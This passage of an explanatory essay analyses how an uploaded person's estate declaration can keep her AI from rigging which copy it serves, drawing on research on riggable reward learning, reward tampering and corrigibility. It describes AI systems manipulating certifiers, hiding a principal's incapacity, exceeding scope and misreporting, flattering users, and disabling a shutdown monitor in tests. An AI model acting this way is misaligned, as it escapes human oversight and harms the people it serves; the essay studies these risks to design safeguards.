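But if the AI removes only the record of the day the edited copy forgot the sister's name, the same sample has about a 1% chance of catching it. For a few matters that could decide the case, such as edits, restarts and memory failures, somebody has to read everything. That is slow and expensive, and it exposes much of Ada's private life to a stranger.

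The certifier should also interview each candidate when it has no help from the AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about systematic differences in how readers see writers and their opinions when an AI has helped with the text. An upload that polished its application with Ada's AI might seem calmer or more sincere than it is. Answers to live questions are better evidence, but a candidate that runs as software could consult another program between words. The certifier would therefore need someone to monitor both the conversation and the machine running the candidate.

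A certifier's independence depends partly on who pays. The American Bar Association warns that someone who pays for another person's lawyer often has different interests from the client, including keeping the cost down. A hosting company that pays the certifier will want a quick approval. Ada's trust should pay the certifier a fixed fee, whatever the result, and the declaration should exclude anyone who has worked for the host, the AI's developer or a candidate within the past five years. This exclusion is most likely to fail because too few certifiers are eligible. If only a dozen laboratories can examine an upload, most of them will have worked for one of these companies, and a strict rule might leave nobody to appoint. Ada could then require each certifier to disclose such ties, and let her sister or any candidate ask the protector for a replacement.

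To guard against undue influence, the certifier should give written reasons that list the records examined, the records that were missing, and any software used to read them. A rejected fork can then challenge a particular mistake instead of complaining about the outcome. Because an AI can write persuasive reasons for either answer, the certifier should write a short draft before consulting one. Separate checks on origin and likeness are still needed, because even a careful certifier can face hundreds of impostors.

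### When someone amends the declaration

Ada signs once, but she or the holder of her office may amend the declaration many times, and each amendment gives an AI another opportunity to influence the person making it. The influence may be undue even if the reason for the amendment is true. Better Chancery's *The Burden to Rebut the Presumption of Undue Influence* describes a Mississippi case about Robinson, a woman with dementia, and Davis, the conservator a court had appointed to manage her affairs. Davis reminded Robinson that one beneficiary and the executrix named in her will had died. Davis then phoned the lawyer from her own phone to arrange an amendment, and both of its changes benefited Davis. The court required Davis to prove that she had acted in good faith, that Robinson had fully understood what she was doing, and that Robinson had received advice from a competent person.

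Ada's AI could do much the same. It might correctly tell her that her chosen certifier has died, and suggest a replacement who has always accepted its summaries. Her instruction to report such things to the solicitor reduces the risk because somebody else can then propose the names, but it fails if the solicitor asks the AI for candidates.

Small yearly amendments can also add up until the declaration leaves most decisions to the AI, without anyone noticing. Each proposed amendment should come with a comparison against the text Ada originally signed, her handwritten note, and the reasons for every change since. This makes amending more tedious, which will sometimes keep a bad term in force. Ada may have changed her mind for good reasons over thirty years, so a large difference from the original is worth asking about but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

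After her death, the holder and the protector need the same protection. The 90-day notice periods in the revocation clause give other people time to object, but an AI can keep talking to the upload throughout, which could mean years of conversation if the upload is running fast. The protector should require independent advice for the upload before the notice period starts and again before the change is confirmed. The protector also needs a separate adviser, because the upload's lawyer works for the upload.

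### If the AI ignores the document

All these safeguards assume that the AI does only what Ada's declaration permits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) report that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that, in internal tests, had exceeded its authorised scope without asking and misreported its own actions. An AI like that could have Ada's declaration in its instructions and still write to the certifier on behalf of the copy it preferred.

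The people around the AI have to hold the powers that matter most. The trustee can keep ownership of the shares and hold the bank passwords. The AI can prepare a sale, but a person at the trust company must approve it through a system that the AI can't operate. The custodian can give the AI a read-only copy of the logs. An AI that decides to obey the edited copy of the person can then write letters on that copy's behalf but can't move the money.

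This arrangement delays Ada's transactions, and a share price may fall while somebody finds the right form. A clerk who receives forty correct requests a day will also soon start approving them without reading them. The AI should therefore be free to pay ordinary bills up to a monthly limit, so that the clerk sees only large sales, new payees, and any change in whose instructions the AI follows.

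## Testing whether an AI can change who counts as its principal

The safeguards against undue influence are meant to stop Ada's AI from interfering with her declaration, or at least to make interfering slow and difficult. She could also write the declaration so that the AI gains nothing by interfering. To check this, her solicitor can treat the declaration as a rule that names the person whose wishes the AI serves, based on events such as a death, a scan or a certificate. He then asks whether anything the AI does can change who is named.

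### What the AI gains by interfering

Suppose the biological Ada has died and two copies want her office. Her original upload would score the AI's work 5 out of 10. The edited copy, which worries less, would score the same work 10. The AI's developers trained it to earn the highest score it can from whoever turns out to be its principal. If it leaves the certifier alone, the edited copy has a 0.1 chance of approval and the upload gets the office otherwise, so the AI expects

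0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

By choosing which records reach the certifier, the AI can raise the edited copy's chance to 0.8. The effort takes time from its other work and costs it one point, whoever wins. It then expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 8,

so it interferes.

Now suppose the declaration names whichever copy came from one particular scan. The clinic's files are muddled, so the AI thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the copy from that scan is the edited one. Nothing the AI sends to the certifier can change where a copy came from. Interfering would only reduce its payoff from 5.5 to 4.5, so it leaves the file alone.

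In this example, each extra 0.1 of probability is worth half a point to the AI. The precautions in the last section increase what the AI loses by interfering. To deter this AI, that loss would have to exceed 3.5 points, or 66.5 points if the edited copy gave scores of 100. Fixing the principal removes the gain, however high the edited copy's scores are.

Interference is also worse by both copies' standards, cutting the upload's score from 5 to 4 and the edited copy's from 10 to 9. The AI gets a higher score only because it has changed which copy scores it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), calls this sacrificing reward with certainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more extreme case, in which a reward-maximising agent can "rewire" itself to receive the top reward from then on and has an incentive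 to do so.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable rules

Armstrong and colleagues studied agents that are still learning what to aim for while they act. The aim is a *reward function*, R, which scores a complete history. A history, h, is the sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. A *learning process*, ρ, gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right reward function after history h. Ada's declaration is a learning process if each R represents one copy's way of scoring histories.

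The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and the history is merely evidence about those facts. Let μ be a possible world and ξ the agent's initial beliefs about which world it is in. There must be a rule, η, that assigns reward functions to worlds so that, for every R and h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The agent can learn more about which world it is in, but it can't choose the world.

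The process is *riggable* if the agent can shift the expected result by choosing how to behave. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h, and let g be whatever has happened so far. The process is *unriggable* if, for every g, the sum

Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, meaning every way the agent might act from then on. In the scoring example, leaving the certifier alone gives a mixture of 0.9 of the upload's scoring and 0.1 of the edited copy's. Interfering gives 0.2 and 0.8. The mixtures differ, so the rule is riggable.

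Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Someone who investigates a fixed fact can't plan to end up believing one answer, because the average of the beliefs she might reach equals the belief she has now. But a process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

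Ada's declaration includes a lottery for copies that started at the same moment. If the AI swaps the two copies' names before the draw, their chances stay the same, so the AI gains nothing unless the draw also decides something else. The certifier should therefore use the draw only to choose between the copies.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions. The uninfluenceable process may have to use strange reward functions, such as one and a half times one person's minus half of another's.

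Whether a rule is riggable depends on the situation as well as the rule's wording. In the paper's main example, a child will take up the career recommended by the first parent it asks. If the parents are certain to agree, the rule is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own career by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, Ada could let her AI approach either of two certifiers if they always agreed, but she can't guarantee that they will.

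Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated robot on a grid of twelve squares. The robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it could visit a parent to learn which career was right. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. This scored 4.9 by the robot's own unresolved aim, but −0.1 by a doctor's standard. A robot designed to follow what the mother would have said, whether or not it asked her, scored 0.9. An AI that expects the certifier to approve a demanding upload has a similar reason never to forward the upload's application. The grid illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often a real system would behave this way.

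### Ada's wording

Armstrong and colleagues show how much timing matters with the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written then, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself.

If Ada gives her office to "the latest certified copy", the AI can still influence which copy that is. It can help the edited copy through certification, or encourage the host to start another copy that is easier to please. "The copy from the scan registered with my solicitor on 3 May 2031" instead depends on which scan was registered, which is settled by the end of that day. This wording works in the scoring example because the clinic used a different scan. If the clinic had used the registered scan, Ada would also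 need the word "unedited", and the AI could try to influence what the certifier counts as an edit.

A declaration that relies on a settled fact still needs careful wording. If it gives authority to "the copy that the log traces to this scan," an AI can change which copy that is by altering the log. If it instead says "the copy that came from this scan," forging the log gains the AI nothing, because the AI knows the log is forged. But the AI must then judge for itself which copy is genuine, and Ada appointed a certifier so that the AI wouldn't make that judgment.

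Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third wording for the envelope, "the reward that would have been written if we had not turned you on". Ada could write "the copy the certifier would have approved if my AI had taken no part". Nobody can observe what the certifier would have done in that case, but the precautions that keep the AI away from the certifier bring the actual approval closer to it.

Ada's actual clause ranks copies by their authorised start, which is hard to alter afterwards. It also requires a copy to run for 30 days without serious failure, and an AI with access to the server could cause a failure on day 29. The biological Ada keeps the office while she is alive and able to decide, and no wording can fix the date of her death in advance. An AI that expected better scores from the upload would therefore gain if she died, or if a doctor found that she could no longer decide.

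### What a fixed rule costs

If Ada permanently names one copy as the principal in 2031, she can't respond to anything she learns later. At 75 she may trust a newer scan more, or the copy made from the old scan may have been damaged. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a paper from August 2026, points out that people who propose tools for governing AI agents assume a principal who persists, watches and can be found. It calls an agent "feralized" if it keeps running after losing its principal and its behaviour drifts from the aim that person gave it. An AI that may serve only one named copy could become feralized if that copy is deleted, so Ada still needs successors and her rule for vacancies.

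Ada can't avoid this drawback just by allowing amendments. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Ada's revocation clause lets the protector approve changes after her death, so an AI that can influence the protector can influence who its principal is.

The holder's wishes can also change, even when the holder is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose preferences an AI should serve when it can change them. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They compare eight possible aims for the AI, all of which have flaws. The table applies these aims to Ada, treating successive holders of her office as one person whose wishes change.

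| Aim | Whose judgement counts | What it permits in Ada's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | Ada's when she signed | Holding later copies to her wishes at 58, even if that makes them miserable |
| **Real-time** | Each holder's at the time | Making the holder easier to please |
| **Final** | The last holder's, looking back | Almost any influence the last holder ends up approving of |
| **Natural shifts** | The person Ada would have become without the AI | Some unwelcome influence, and no help in improving on those wishes |
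| **Constrained** | Each holder's, if the AI leaves the development of their wishes unchanged | Often little more than doing nothing |
| **Myopic** | The present holder's, for the next step only | Pleasing the holder today at the cost of trust later |
| **Privileged** | One version that somebody picks as correct | Whatever that version wants |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version's at once | Only conduct that each version likes at least as much as having no AI |

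Real-time scoring, in which the person living through each moment judges it, can reward an AI for changing that person, even though it seems respectful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 because Bob objects, but every later step scores +100 because he now approves. Over three or more steps, the AI gets the highest total score by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a changed person would give a high enough average score, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them.

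Serving the earlier self is no better for Derek, an example adapted from Parfit. He wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become one. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps him in it because his earlier self would have approved. Ada's AI could similarly make an upload stick to her old thrift long after it stopped benefiting anyone. Neither philosophers' arguments about earlier and later selves nor the mathematics settles which self should prevail.

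An AI that looks only one step ahead has less reason to plan for a future principal who is easier to please. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent rewarded for its present step, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the present approval, so it might flatter the certifier.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. When the biological Ada and her three copies disagree about her shares, there may be no trade that all four prefer to having no AI, in which case the AI would leave the portfolio alone while mortgage interest accrues. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this "no AI" baseline is difficult to define in practice, as it would be for Ada, whose AI has managed her money for twenty years.

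Their examples show that each aim can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers also assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change. A real AI would have to estimate this, which they reasonably think would make the problem harder.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of assuming that preferences stay fixed. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Ada's protector could reasonably ask whether a proposed amendment meets these criteria. They also cite research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so the protector's questions could change what the upload wants.

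### Judging plans by the present principal's wishes

Ada could let the principal change but have the AI judge every plan by its current principal's wishes. In the scoring example, suppose the upload already holds the office and the edited copy is trying to replace it. The AI would judge the result of helping the edited copy by the upload's standards, which give that result 4 instead of 5, so the AI wouldn't help.

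*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its aims if it judges possible changes by its present aims. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents that can rewrite their own aims. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the 2016 paper concludes that this ability is harmless exactly when the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

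That protects Ada against an AI that seeks an easier principal, but the AI might also resist a legitimate successor. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two designs. One accounts for how a change in its aims will change its later actions. The other plans as though it will keep pursuing its present aims, even if those aims will change.

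They work out what each agent would do on a grid where it should gather diamonds but starts with a faulty reward for gathering rocks. Visiting the user corrects the fault, and the agent can also alter the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-seeking agent alters the rewards so that both rocks and diamonds are valuable, then collects both. The agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores the coming change neither avoids the user nor alters the rewards, so it gathers diamonds as intended.

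Suppose the biological Ada would give a score of 5 to a future run according to her own wishes and 2 to one run according to the upload's. A doctor has an even chance of soon finding her unable to decide, which would pass her authority to the upload. An AI that takes this possible change into account expects a score of 3.5 if it does nothing. Hiding her confusion from the doctor would keep her in charge but lower the score by one point, for an expected 4, so the AI hides it. An AI that ignores the possible change expects 5 if it does nothing and 4 if it hides her confusion, so it lets the doctor see her.

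For an orderly succession, Ada would want the AI that ignores the coming change when it plans. But that AI might sign a ten-year lease the day before an upload with other plans takes over, and it would make no special effort to keep out an impostor. Ada could leave that protection to the certifier and the trustee. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the AI's aims from accidents matters more than letting the user change them.

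The result also depends on assumptions that may fail, such as that the AI's aims affect the world only through its own actions. If the clinic gave better data to any AI that served its copy, switching principals could let the AI do better even by Ada's standards. Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams and call for experiments to check that the designs work in practice.

### Tests on language models

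Trained language models have learned to influence whoever scores them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. A model that failed to book a ticket learned to say that it had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this. They did so even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved properly with the rest. Ada's solicitor could therefore test her AI himself and find nothing wrong, even if it manipulates an upload that is easily flattered.

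Williams and colleagues also used other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, and no model had a chance to change who its principal was.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to make an AI accept new aims without seeking or resisting them. Applied to Ada's AI, it has four parts:

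1. The AI can refuse a change of principal at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. Its score for an action is what the present principal would expect from that action if the AI refused the change.
3. It gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting the change.
4. It receives the score when it chooses the action, before the action has any effect, and takes no account of later scores.

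If paying the bills is worth 5 points, doing so while accepting a change scores 5 + δ. Hiding the certifier's letter loses a point, so it scores at most 4 + δ. Promoting the edited copy also loses a point and scores at most 4 + δ, because that copy's generosity doesn't affect the score. The AI therefore pays the bills and accepts whatever the certifier decides. This holds only if obstruction lowers the score at least slightly, because if the AI could hide the letter without losing points, it would score the same either way.

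Hudson proves these properties for idealised agents and supports them with two experiments on small grids. In a third test, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed version of their goal, the figure fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, so an AI that accepts correction may still do the job badly. The test changed only the prompt. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to make the behaviour more robust, but has not yet tested this.

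Hudson's agents accept changes that arrive through designated channels, and he warns that people must be careful about who may use them. In Ada's case, the channel is the one the protector uses to confirm a new holder or new terms. If the edited copy gained control of that channel, an AI built this way would accept the edited copy as its principal.
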